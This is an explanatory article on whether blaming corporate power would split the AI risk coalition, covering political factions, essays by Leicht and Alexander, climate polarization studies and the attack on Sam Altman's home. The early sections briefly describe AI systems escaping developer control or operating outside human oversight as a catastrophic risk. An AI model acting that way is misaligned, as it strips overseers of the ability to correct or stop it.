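# Would structural critiques of technology companies fracture the AI risk coalition?

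## The AI risk coalition and the claim that it would split

The AI risk coalition is the loose set of researchers, company staff, officials, politicians and campaign groups that support action against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has no common program. Its members broadly agree that the danger is serious but disagree about its cause. Some see a technical problem that any builder of powerful systems would face. Others blame the companies that build these systems, the concentration of money and power in a few firms, or capitalism itself. Members also disagree about whether to voice that blame in public, because some of it would fall on other members' employers, donors and political allies.

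Definitions of catastrophic risk differ in how large the harm must be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the AI transparency act that became law that month, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act lists three routes to such harm: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and escaping the control of the developer or user. Many members of the coalition fear much greater harm, up to human extinction.

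Loss of control is the least familiar item on that list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an imminent concern. It also describes two ways control could be lost without a technical failure. People might deliberately release highly independent systems, or AI might gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. So even a mainstream scientific account of the danger leaves some room for institutions and incentives among the causes.

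### What the camps worry about

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed mainly at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. The name could cover any project to reduce harm from AI, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins with that simple view. It then points out that the view fits badly with how safety researchers talk, since they largely discuss catastrophic risks from future systems.

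AI ethics is research and advocacy aimed mainly at present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and at who holds power over the technology. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), its researchers have prioritized fairness, accountability, transparency and immediate social effects. AI ethics and AI safety also differ over evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, contrast probabilistic models of risk with structural accounts of harm, and describe safety research as mostly anticipatory and ethics research as long concerned with injustice and tangible harm. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. But explanations that start from who holds power are close to standard method in AI ethics, while in AI safety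 they can seem off topic.

Labor groups care first about jobs, pay and consent. The evidence on jobs was thin in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and it reported that economists disagreed about future effects. Unions also do not form a single bloc. In *The AI Factions*, a September 2026 guide to AI politics, Gage writes that building trades unions want the construction work from data centers, actors and screenwriters are in a separate fight over training data, and teachers' unions fund a campaign group that opposes the industry's political money.

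People who come to AI from national security think about weapons, cyberattacks and China. Concern about China gives them a reason both to build quickly and to restrict what American firms may sell. The American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supports it. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, advocates who took alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) to conservative lawmakers report that the themes that resonated were technological supremacy and national security.

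That dispute over chips comes from The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an August 2026 article that divides conservatives into three camps. Skeptics, often religious or populist, worry about displaced workers, children and families, and vast power in the hands of a tiny elite. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida have voiced such concerns. Techno-optimists, who are few but rich and close to the White House, want development as fast as possible. Most elected Republicans fall between these camps and are generally pro-business and open to persuasion. A warning that talk of corporate power will "lose conservatives" is therefore much more plausible for the business-minded middle than for the skeptics, who talk that way themselves.

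### A statement that named no culprit

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, which many of these people signed. Its single sentence asks the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, climate campaigner Bill McKibben and professors from Beijing also signed, as did Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of the safety and ethics fields. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center called the signatories a "historic coalition" and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

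The sentence mentions no company, cause or remedy. It was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously, and it needed none of those details to do so. Heads of AI companies could sign without conceding anything about their own conduct. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters also agreed with the wording, though only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a survey the next year.

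The statement doesn't show that silence about blame held the signatories together. Signing it didn't require anyone to accept a law, a cost or a delay, so it didn't test the alliance, and there was no version naming a culprit to compare it with. The agreement was also shallow. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, saw "deeply divided factions" behind the declarations of the period, some motivated by far-future risks, some by the practical problems of chatbots and deepfakes, and others by revenue or national security.

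### The factions in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the divisions had names, organizations and, in some cases, campaign funds. The Higher Ground Institute publishes a running guide to them by its executive director, Kate Gage. Gage counts six factions in the November 6 edition, *The AI factions* (2026), published three days after the US midterm elections.

The Tech Right, funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects abundance from AI. It believes that regulation helps China and protects incumbents, and it wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws (preemption). The AI Safety faction, which draws heavily on Anthropic and its staff, wants binding rules for the leading developers and wants the issue to be bipartisan. The AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on campaigns. MAGA Populists, who are part of Donald Trump's movement, turned against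 data centers in large numbers, and both the safety and industry camps courted Republican candidates who share the populists' worries. Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

AI Populists are the sixth faction and the one that matters most to this question. They think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, and they want to make the industry's money a political liability for any politician who takes it. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund their campaigns. In the September edition, Gage distinguished them from the other factions, which start by asking what AI is, because they start by asking who has power.

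The factions also use the same words to mean different things, which makes them seem to agree more than they do. According to Gage, "safety" refers to extinction risk for the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination for AI Ethics, and child protection for the MAGA camp, while the Tech Right sees it as a disguise for rules that favor big incumbents. "Accountability" can mean testing models or bringing antitrust suits and issuing subpoenas.

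The AI risk coalition spans several of Gage's six factions. Its core is the AI Safety faction, and it extends into others when they back the same measure. Gage's map shows well where political money and public argument come from, but it is less useful for tracking two of the groups that people fear would leave the coalition. National-security officials have no faction of their own, and industry researchers are spread across several. AI company staff, for example, donate to both the AI Safety faction and the populists.

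### How far a structural critique goes

A structural critique traces AI risk to economic or political arrangements, such as profit incentives, corporate concentration or inequality, and not only to technical failure. The term covers a wide range of critiques, and arguments about their effects often shift between very different ones.

Criticism of what a particular company does is at the mild end of the range. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, one of several activists who aimed their protests at AI developers instead of governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his tactical reasoning that a company feels pressure from people who come every day. This kind of complaint is barely structural, because the company could answer it by behaving differently and a rival's employee could agree with it entirely.

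Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, goes further and faults all AI companies, regardless of how any one of them behaves. De Simone told Transformer that some safety advocates wrongly divide the companies into good and bad ones, when all of them are in the same race to the bottom.

Critics of the industry's concentrated power also argue that a few companies and their owners have too much say over the technology and over the governments meant to regulate it. The AI Populists' program is the clearest example on the left. On the right, Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, warns of "technofeudalism", a future that wealthy tech interests impose on ordinary Americans. This criticism leads to remedies like antitrust action, public control, or limits on data centers or political money. A safer model from the same companies would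 not satisfy any of these critics.

The broadest critiques target capitalism itself, or at least the pursuit of profit as the driver of AI development, regardless of the firm. One reader made a similar argument in reply to *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The reader wrote that safety-minded people joined AI companies as "enablers" because they were too trusting of the commercial motive, and that they would otherwise have worked against AI on the public side. An industry researcher can accept the case against a careless competitor and still resist this argument because it makes the researcher's own job part of the problem.

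Evidence about one degree of structural critique does not carry over to another. A senator who stays in the coalition while colleagues denounce Big Tech might leave if they denounced private ownership. A structural critique is also different from a demanding policy. The LessWrong essay warns strongly against political baggage and would have advocates drop commentary on housing, immigration or the Middle East. Yet it counts "impose liability on the richest companies on Earth" among the things AI safety cannot avoid asking for.

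### Fracture, agenda capture and polarization

People who say that structural critique would "split" the coalition may be predicting any of three outcomes. Members might leave, they might stay while the coalition's purpose changes, or the public and the parties might take opposite sides, whatever the members do. Each outcome can occur without the others, so a fact that refutes one prediction may not refute the rest.

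A fracture is a loss of coalition members or of joint action, and it shows in withdrawals, refusals to sign, lost votes or lost funding. The prediction would gain support if researchers, officials or conservatives who had backed action on catastrophic risk stopped doing so once structural language appeared, and gave that language as their reason. It would lose support if the same people kept signing, testifying and donating alongside groups that attack corporate power. A raw count of departures would mislead, because the coalition has other quarrels. Gage describes one inside AI safety between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to shut development down, and the camp around Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving. A departure over that dispute would not be evidence about the effect of criticizing capitalism. The count would also miss people whom the language puts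 off before they join, and only experiments and surveys are likely to find them.

Agenda capture occurs when the aims of members who joined a coalition later displace its original aim. Leicht gave a full account of the mechanism in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. A mass movement needs steady demands and visible wins, but useful safety policies change as the technology changes, and nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. The movement would therefore drift toward causes that offer both, and anti-corporate feeling is high on Leicht's list of these. The coalition might well grow while this happened, so membership figures cannot test the claim, but the text of bills, platforms and joint statements can. Capture is under way if provisions on dangerous capabilities or loss of control shrink or disappear as labor and anti-monopoly groups join, but not if those provisions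 survive alongside new ones on jobs or surveillance.

The worry has some basis in what the populists want. Gage describes them as treating surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as legitimate concerns and as ways to raise demands about power and wealth. They are open about this strategy, and its aim is not to address catastrophic risk. Whether it pushes catastrophic risk aside depends on who writes the final text.

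Polarization is the sorting of opinion on an issue by political party. Evidence for it here would have to show a change over time, either a gap between Republican and Democratic voters that widens after structural arguments spread or roll-call votes that shift from mixed to party-line. A gap that stays small while those arguments become common would count against the claim. The gap is fairly small to begin with. The American Conservative reports some research in which conservatives view AI a little more favorably than liberals do, and other surveys with negligible differences. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition that ranged from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren to Bannon and Hawley. Many of these opponents talk about corporate power, and that did not stop them from winning together. However, the vote was about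 preempting state laws, which senators could oppose without any view on catastrophic risk.

Even if the gap widened, it would not be clear who had caused it. The LessWrong essay relies on the history of climate change, an issue with about as universal an appeal as campaigners could devise. It puts some of the blame on undisciplined activists but more on the threatened industries, which spent decades and billions making climate look like a left-wing cause. Something similar may already be happening to Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that organizes against data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets have disavowed the group and that it faces accusations of being a left-aligned front, although its spokesman was a Trump surrogate in 2016 and it campaigns for an "America First" AI policy. If opponents can attach a party label to a group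 like that, careful wording will protect the coalition less than advocates of silence suppose.

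## The argument that blaming corporate power drives allies away

Most of the people who make this argument at length want governments to act on catastrophic risk. They object for practical reasons, because anger at companies attracts supporters who want other things and gives opponents an easy way to discredit the rest of the coalition. Leicht's September 2025 essay gives the fullest version of the argument, and agenda capture is only one step in it.

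### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht begins by arguing that warnings about loss of control have had plenty of press without becoming a political platform. A movement big enough to worry politicians would therefore have to recruit by drawing on feelings people already have, such as fear for their jobs, dislike of technology companies, or concern about inequality and the environment. Leicht treats blaming companies as something a mass movement would need, and doesn't try to show that the blame is mistaken.

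The movement's demands have to stay fixed, but useful policy shifts with the quality of Chinese models and the share of computing power that goes into training, among other things. Changing a demand can feel like betrayal to people who joined because of it. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 training operations, would already have been defending an unworkable position in 2025. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, but AI safety has no such count.

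Leicht contrasts this with Brexit, where one fixed demand held a very mixed coalition together and the UK Independence Party did poorly after the referendum. The example is weaker than it looks, because much of that coalition later regrouped behind the same leader, Nigel Farage, with wider demands about migration and control. A populist movement can therefore survive a change of demands, though that does little for anyone who wanted the original policy.

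A large movement also lets politicians choose how to satisfy it. If they hear only that voters want AI regulated, they can pass a popular law that does nothing about catastrophic risk. The advocates who helped create the pressure then have little say over what passes.

Leicht thinks two existing assets would also suffer: public support that looks genuine and the credibility of experts. Leicht attributes the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws partly to senators' belief that the opposition was spontaneous, and thinks the opposition avoided accusations of being manufactured only because PauseAI's contribution was tiny next to Steve Bannon's. Senior administration officials already watch where safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the big funders. Experts are vulnerable because few people outside the field can tell a protester from a policy researcher,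 particularly if the same donors pay both. Opponents can therefore blame the researcher for whatever the protester does. Leicht accepts that radical activists sometimes help moderates (the radical flank effect), but only where the public sees the two as clearly distinct.

Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow organizations modeled on Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by supporting legislation against child sexual abuse material. Leicht suggests similar groups for labor and for artists' copyright. Unions and artists would keep accusing the companies under their own names, while safety groups and their funders kept some distance. Leicht objects to merging these causes into one movement built by safety donors.

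The argument is a forecast, which Leicht supports with reasoning and analogies. The closest analogy is the harm to AI safety from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had funded some work in the field. That episode shows that a scandal can hurt people who had no part in it, but it had nothing to do with criticizing corporations.

### Whether corporate power is a "second cause"

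The LessWrong essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* gives a similar warning but makes a different argument. It uses the example of a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, goes on television about it, and between appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. People would reasonably wonder how serious the asteroid was. The essay also argues that each unrelated opinion loses some goodwill among listeners who disagree with it, and that this hurts the whole movement.

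AI safety can't stay out of politics if it asks governments to control computing power or sign treaties, and the writer doesn't want it to. The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, which the mission needs, from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. It lists licensing, treaties and liability as load-bearing and feminism, immigration and housing as hobbies, but it doesn't include corporate power in either list.

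The essay defines the mission as ensuring that humanity does not die and is not "fully disempowered", which supplies a test for claims about corporate power. One claim that passes easily is that competition pushes companies to skimp on safety, so voluntary promises will not hold and the law has to bind everyone. Without that claim, an advocate would struggle to explain why a licensing rule was necessary. General complaints about inequality and the view that private ownership is unjust both fail, because none of the measures on the writer's list depends on them.

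The hard case is the fear that a few people will use AI to control everyone else. One reader argued in the essay's comments that safety researchers are making this more likely by learning to align AI with a powerful few and by proposing laws that would restrict it to them. The reader wanted the safety movement to become much warier of power. If disempowerment by other humans counts as disempowerment, that objection is part of the mission and the exemption covers it. Another reader observed that many people in AI safety see their various causes as one cause, or as having one root. For them, the distinction between load-bearing and hobby politics would be of little use.

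Even the politics that the writer exempts can put allies off. The writer concedes that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing to Americans, whatever reason an advocate gives for it, and proposes three rules to limit the damage. Safety organizations should be formally nonpartisan, people with public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should deliberately look for champions in both parties, offering each side a reason to care that fits its existing beliefs. The last rule is hard to reconcile with a ban on talking about corporate power, because the Republicans whom the writer considers reachable include Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, who are already hostile to big technology companies.

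Readers also disputed whether a second cause really hides the first. One contrasted Greta Thunberg, who seemed to have dropped climate for other issues, with the software campaigner Richard Stallman, who posts about everything but whose alarm about the climate is still obvious. The writer answered that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes for no benefit. Neither example involves someone attacking the industry behind the danger. Criticism of that industry is much more closely related to the danger than zoning is to an asteroid.

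### The reason given for each ally

The case for keeping company researchers friendly is older than the current factions. Scott Alexander made it in a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answering readers who asked why AI safety people didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He admitted that the arrangement was odd. Safety advocates had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they went to the same parties as the people building the systems, as if Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community".

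Alexander nonetheless found the argument for turning on the companies "pretty slim". He argued that a shaming campaign would do most harm to the companies susceptible to it, which were the ones with safety teams. The lead would pass to firms that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, or eventually to China. Safety researchers would risk losing funding, access to the newest models and the companies' cooperation on stopgap measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers, who were then neutral or mildly positive about safety, might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as "a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life".

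That last prediction is the closest the essay comes to forecasting a fracture. Alexander offers no survey to support it, and it concerns a campaign to stop or slow the work, which a researcher could resent even if nobody mentioned profit. Alexander also makes a structural critique in the essay, describing profit-seeking companies and power-seeking governments in a race that leaves them little time for long-term safety. Many engineers might find that easier to accept than a charge of recklessness, because the blame falls on the race rather than on them.

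Alexander and anti-monopoly campaigners also disagree on substance, and better wording won't remove that conflict. Alexander would rather see one careful team with a clear lead than many competitors. The essay discusses rules that would let only three big companies do the research, slowly, and Alexander, who is "sort-of-libertarian", would reluctantly accept them if necessary. Anti-monopoly campaigners want nearly the opposite. Yet Alexander also imagined that a coalition of fairness advocates, anti-tech conservatives, organized labor and civil libertarians might one day slow AI down, and so doesn't rule out the alliance that others now fear.

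For government officials, the reason is national strength. American rules don't bind China, so an official who sees AI companies as national assets may take an attack on them as a proposal to fall behind China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had won unanimous support in the Group of 20 for guidelines favoring lighter regulation. Trump deflected questions about AI safety and stressed being ahead of China.

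Officials who hold that view were never in the coalition, so structural critique can't drive them out of it. The argument depends on other officials, who fear an AI-assisted attack or a loss of control and want rules, but also want American companies to stay ahead. They probably care more about the remedy than the diagnosis, since a breakup would split up a national champion while an incident-reporting law would leave it intact.

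The argument is that conservatives distrust regulation and will come to doubt any danger that seems to require it, a reaction psychologists call solution aversion. But a request for regulation could provoke the same reaction even without a critique of corporations. And not all conservatives distrust regulation. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reported that conservative groups had formed an alliance on AI to put the interests of "children, workers, and creators" first. That wording implies that somebody else's interests have been coming first. The LessWrong essay gives a stronger reason for caution, which is that Republicans hold power, so losing even a modest number of them could seriously hurt the coalition.

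### Alliances that depend on a vague word

AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how plain speaking could break up an alliance even if it offended nobody. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) defines a "conflationary alliance" as one that forms around a word its members understand differently but all use for something they value. The confusion helps the alliance grow, because a word with more meanings lets more people join. If someone defines the word precisely, the members discover that they were defending different things and split into smaller groups. Alliances that last therefore tend to resist clarification, sometimes on purpose and sometimes from habit.

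Critch developed the idea from roughly thirty informal conversations between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". They gave seventeen different answers, including introspection, being awake, and a sense of where one's body is. More than 80% seemed surprised by the others' answers. Critch took few notes and reported the results from memory, and one reviewer on the forum marked the post down for misleading methods. Another reviewer thought the method couldn't support the conclusion but found the concept valuable. The concept is best treated as a hypothesis about alliances, unsupported by any measured effect.

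Critch mentions "safety" and "alignment" as possible further cases but declines to argue for them. "Safety" is a good candidate because Gage's factions use it so differently. A structural critique would make the different meanings within such an alliance clear. If a speaker says that AI is unsafe because a few companies control it, a listener who used "unsafe" to mean that nobody knows how to control the system itself would learn that the two of them had never agreed.

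The hypothesis predicts a fracture, but it also makes the loss look smaller. An alliance whose members don't realize they disagree can sign a statement, but it will have difficulty drafting a law. A statute has to define its terms, so the alliance would split at that stage even if everyone had kept quiet about capitalism. Members who know they disagree and support the same clause anyway have no such confusion for a critic to expose.

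### How American opinion on climate divided

Climate change is the precedent people cite most often, and researchers have measured it. Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) used nearly 200 polls to track public skepticism, annually from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001, and compared it with several possible causes. Cues from Democratic leaders in the news were the most consistent predictor. ZME Science (2020) quotes the study's finding that these cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion".

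Republicans moved away from climate science after prominent Democrats took it up. Changes in opinion didn't predict later changes in the cues, according to Big Think. It also describes a survey experiment in which the two researchers showed nearly 3,000 adults a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. The results again suggested that cues from leaders made some people more skeptical.

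Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many of them reject the scientific consensus. Following political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. Distrust of scientists alone wouldn't explain that difference. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) suggests that most people use their party's position as a shortcut because they can't judge the science for themselves. Voters may do the same with AI risk, since they are hardly better able to judge whether an AI system could escape control.

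*Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that news stories and outside events, as well as politicians, shaped the climate agenda there, for better and for worse.

None of this shows that anti-corporate language caused the split, and the order of events counts against it. Oil, coal and car companies campaigned together against emission limits through the Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989. The campaign to make universities and churches sell their fossil-fuel shares, which put the companies at the center of climate activism, took off only around 2012, near the end of Merkley and Stecula's data. Environmentalists had attacked oil companies long before that, and some of the Democratic speeches that put Republicans off presumably did too. But blaming the companies became the movement's main theme only after the industry had started campaigning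 and the parties had moved far apart.

That order fits the account in *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, which blames the split partly on the threatened industries and partly on the fact that the remedies for climate change happened to resemble what the left already wanted. AI also has rich industries under threat and remedies that sound left-wing, whether or not anyone criticizes capitalism. So the climate precedent supports the essay's warning that hostile actors will try to tie the issue to one party, but it offers little reason to think that avoiding criticism of corporate power would stop them.

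Republicans' reactions may depend on who is speaking. If Democrats become the most audible voices on extinction risk, even the most neutral wording might put Republicans off, while an attack on the companies from Hawley might not. A partisan split also isn't inevitable in every country. One reader of the essay pointed to polling in which almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, Farage's right-wing party, supported action on climate.

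### Guilt by association

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors alleged that he had traveled there to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

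Within days of the attempted firebombing, opponents of AI safety blamed the field for it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). According to the NonZero Newsletter, Krishnan also called the attack the logical outcome of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The newsletter's own writer thought Silicon Valley's self-serving libertarianism deserved some of the blame. The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), called the suspect a "PauseAI member" and the attack the predictable end of an ideology "backed by billions".

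PauseAI (2026) replied that the suspect had held no role in the group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which drew a warning from moderators. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) condemned the attack the same day.

Leicht had predicted this kind of blame seven months earlier, and the events fit the prediction well. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress, but on landing had to answer questions about the suspect instead. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, of feeling "really smeared". Elmore had expelled the founders of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, because they wanted to break the law, but in April both groups faced the same questions. Mauro Lubrano, who studies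 anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman that such groups are easy to conflate.

However, the case counts against the argument that structural critique drives allies away. In a document that police found on him, the suspect wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". Opponents seized on those words, which express the coalition's core message as people state it when they leave politics out. Avoiding criticism of corporate power would therefore have protected nobody that week.

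Hostility to the companies came mainly from onlookers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes strangers on Instagram and Reddit who cheered the attack or offered to fund the suspect's bail, while people in AI safety condemned it. Critics of corporate power could easily face similar accusations. A few days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center. The council member found a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat, but police gave no motive.

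The suspect's state of mind limits what anyone can conclude about rhetoric and violence. In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Transformer adds that decades of dire warnings about the climate produced no comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. Psychosis has no bearing on how opponents assigned blame, which is what matters for the coalition. But Krishnan and Tan were already critics, and the news coverage names no researcher, official or lawmaker who stopped supporting action on AI risk because of the attack.

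An organization may part with a staff member to avoid this kind of association, as the Center for AI Safety had already shown. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, an award-winning journalist, to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation", according to its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. It parted with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced from a podcast in which Sherman said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the country's AI labs and "burn them down". The center said that the connotations of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman regretted the remark and told Transformer that it meant the public would reasonably want AI shut down once it understood the risk.

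*dirk's quick takes*, a forum post, called the decision a surrender to a pressure campaign, and supporters of AI safety argued about it in the replies. One commenter guessed that the center was protecting its image, and counted it as one of perhaps two groups that lobbied for AI laws, spoke openly about extinction and still looked respectable enough for big donors. Another thought people needed to say what Sherman had said, but perhaps from a different organization, which is close to Leicht's advice to keep groups separate. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the brokerage firm Robinhood, as its head of public engagement.

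The organization quickly cut a tie when a colleague's words became a liability. It is not publicly known whether any donor or lawmaker had threatened to leave. Because the words were about arson, the episode says little about how allies react to criticism of corporate power. A case in which a spokesperson had called for breaking up Google would be a much better test.

### A worked example with invented votes

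Suppose a bill to regulate advanced AI needs 60 votes in a hypothetical legislature with 47 members on the left and 53 on the right. Presented as a technical safety measure, the bill gets 40 votes from the left and 18 from the right, two short of passing. Presenting it as a check on corporate power would win over some of the 7 holdouts on the left but lose some of the 18 supporters on the right. The bill would then pass only if it gained at least two more votes than it lost.

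| Votes gained on the left | Votes lost on the right | Total | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 61 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 57 | No |
| 7 | 5 | 60 | Yes, just |
| 7 | 6 | 59 | No |

The last two rows show why the original split between left and right matters. Even if the new presentation wins all seven remaining votes on the left, it fails if it loses more than five on the right. If the original 58 votes had been 30 from the left and 28 from the right, the sponsors could have lost as many as 15 on the right by winning all 17 remaining on the left.

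Net figures can also hide a fracture. The net loss of two votes in the first row might mean that five pro-business members left and three populists joined. The bill would still pass with 61 votes, and people on both sides of this debate could say the result supported their view.

A veto can matter more than any of these totals. Suppose the president is on the right and will sign the technical version but not the one about corporate power. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes, and the corporate power version would get only 65 even if it won every holdout on the left and lost nobody on the right. The sponsors would do better to seek two more votes for the technical version than to rely on 61 for the other. A committee chair who can refuse to schedule a vote can also block a bill alone. If that chair is on the left and won't move a bill that goes easy on the companies, the technical version never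 reaches the floor.

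## The argument that a coalition silent on corporate power is weaker

People who want the AI risk coalition to criticize corporate power give three independent kinds of reason. Some say that companies competing for profit produce the danger, so an explanation of it that leaves them out is wrong. Some say that only organized groups such as unions can counter the industry's money. Others say that the movement's closeness to AI companies has already driven away allies in AI ethics and labor.

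### Competition for profit as the cause

*Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, made the causal argument to readers who had mostly heard about AI's effects on discrimination and jobs. A company that releases a system early keeps the reward, while everyone else carries part of the risk. Google, for example, was alarmed by the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. It declared a "code red", accepted more risk than before and released its chatbot Bard over the opposition of its staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar".

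Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has said that intentions don't matter much when competition is so intense. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organizations with a mission, and all came to depend on much bigger companies. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but Google raised their pay and they stayed. A developer at one leading lab told Lovely that the people in charge wanted profit mainly to help them raise money, and that investors then pushed for more profit.

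OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to resist that push, since its duty was to humanity and not to investors. When it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, and Altman was back within a week. Lovely reports that the board acted mostly because it had stopped trusting Altman, though many people saw the outcome as a defeat of safety by profit. The episode shows that a charter can't restrain a company whose staff and investors want to carry on, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone was trying to slow AI down.

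Lovely ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity", but much of the evidence comes under the heading "Capitalism Makes It Worse", a weaker but better supported claim. Nobody knows how to make a very powerful system reliably follow complex human values, and a public laboratory with no competitors would face the same problem. Competition gives developers less time to solve this problem and makes them less careful. Many safety researchers already accept that competition has this effect, as Hendrycks's remark suggests.

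The main objection to the stronger claim is that governments also race to develop dangerous technology. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and had disasters at Chernobyl and at a germ-weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research than the United States did. China's government steers and funds much of its AI industry for security and growth. Removing shareholders wouldn't remove the danger if governments would build dangerous AI without them.

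Defenders of the causal argument reply that a government has more reasons to hesitate than a company does. A company gains directly when AI replaces paid workers, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against unemployment and unrest. Governments also have more reason to pay for preventing harm to the public. This makes it plausible that capitalism speeds up AI development, but it doesn't show that another economic system would avoid a race, especially between two governments that fear each other's weapons. The Soviet record also suggests that states are not reliably cautious.

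Lovely also argued that an American slowdown would probably slow China, which relied heavily on reproducing foreign research. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and two co-authors reported in 2023 that the Chinese researchers they interviewed put their country's language models at least two or three years behind. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind, which leaves much less room for the United States to slow down alone.

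### Power as the common cause

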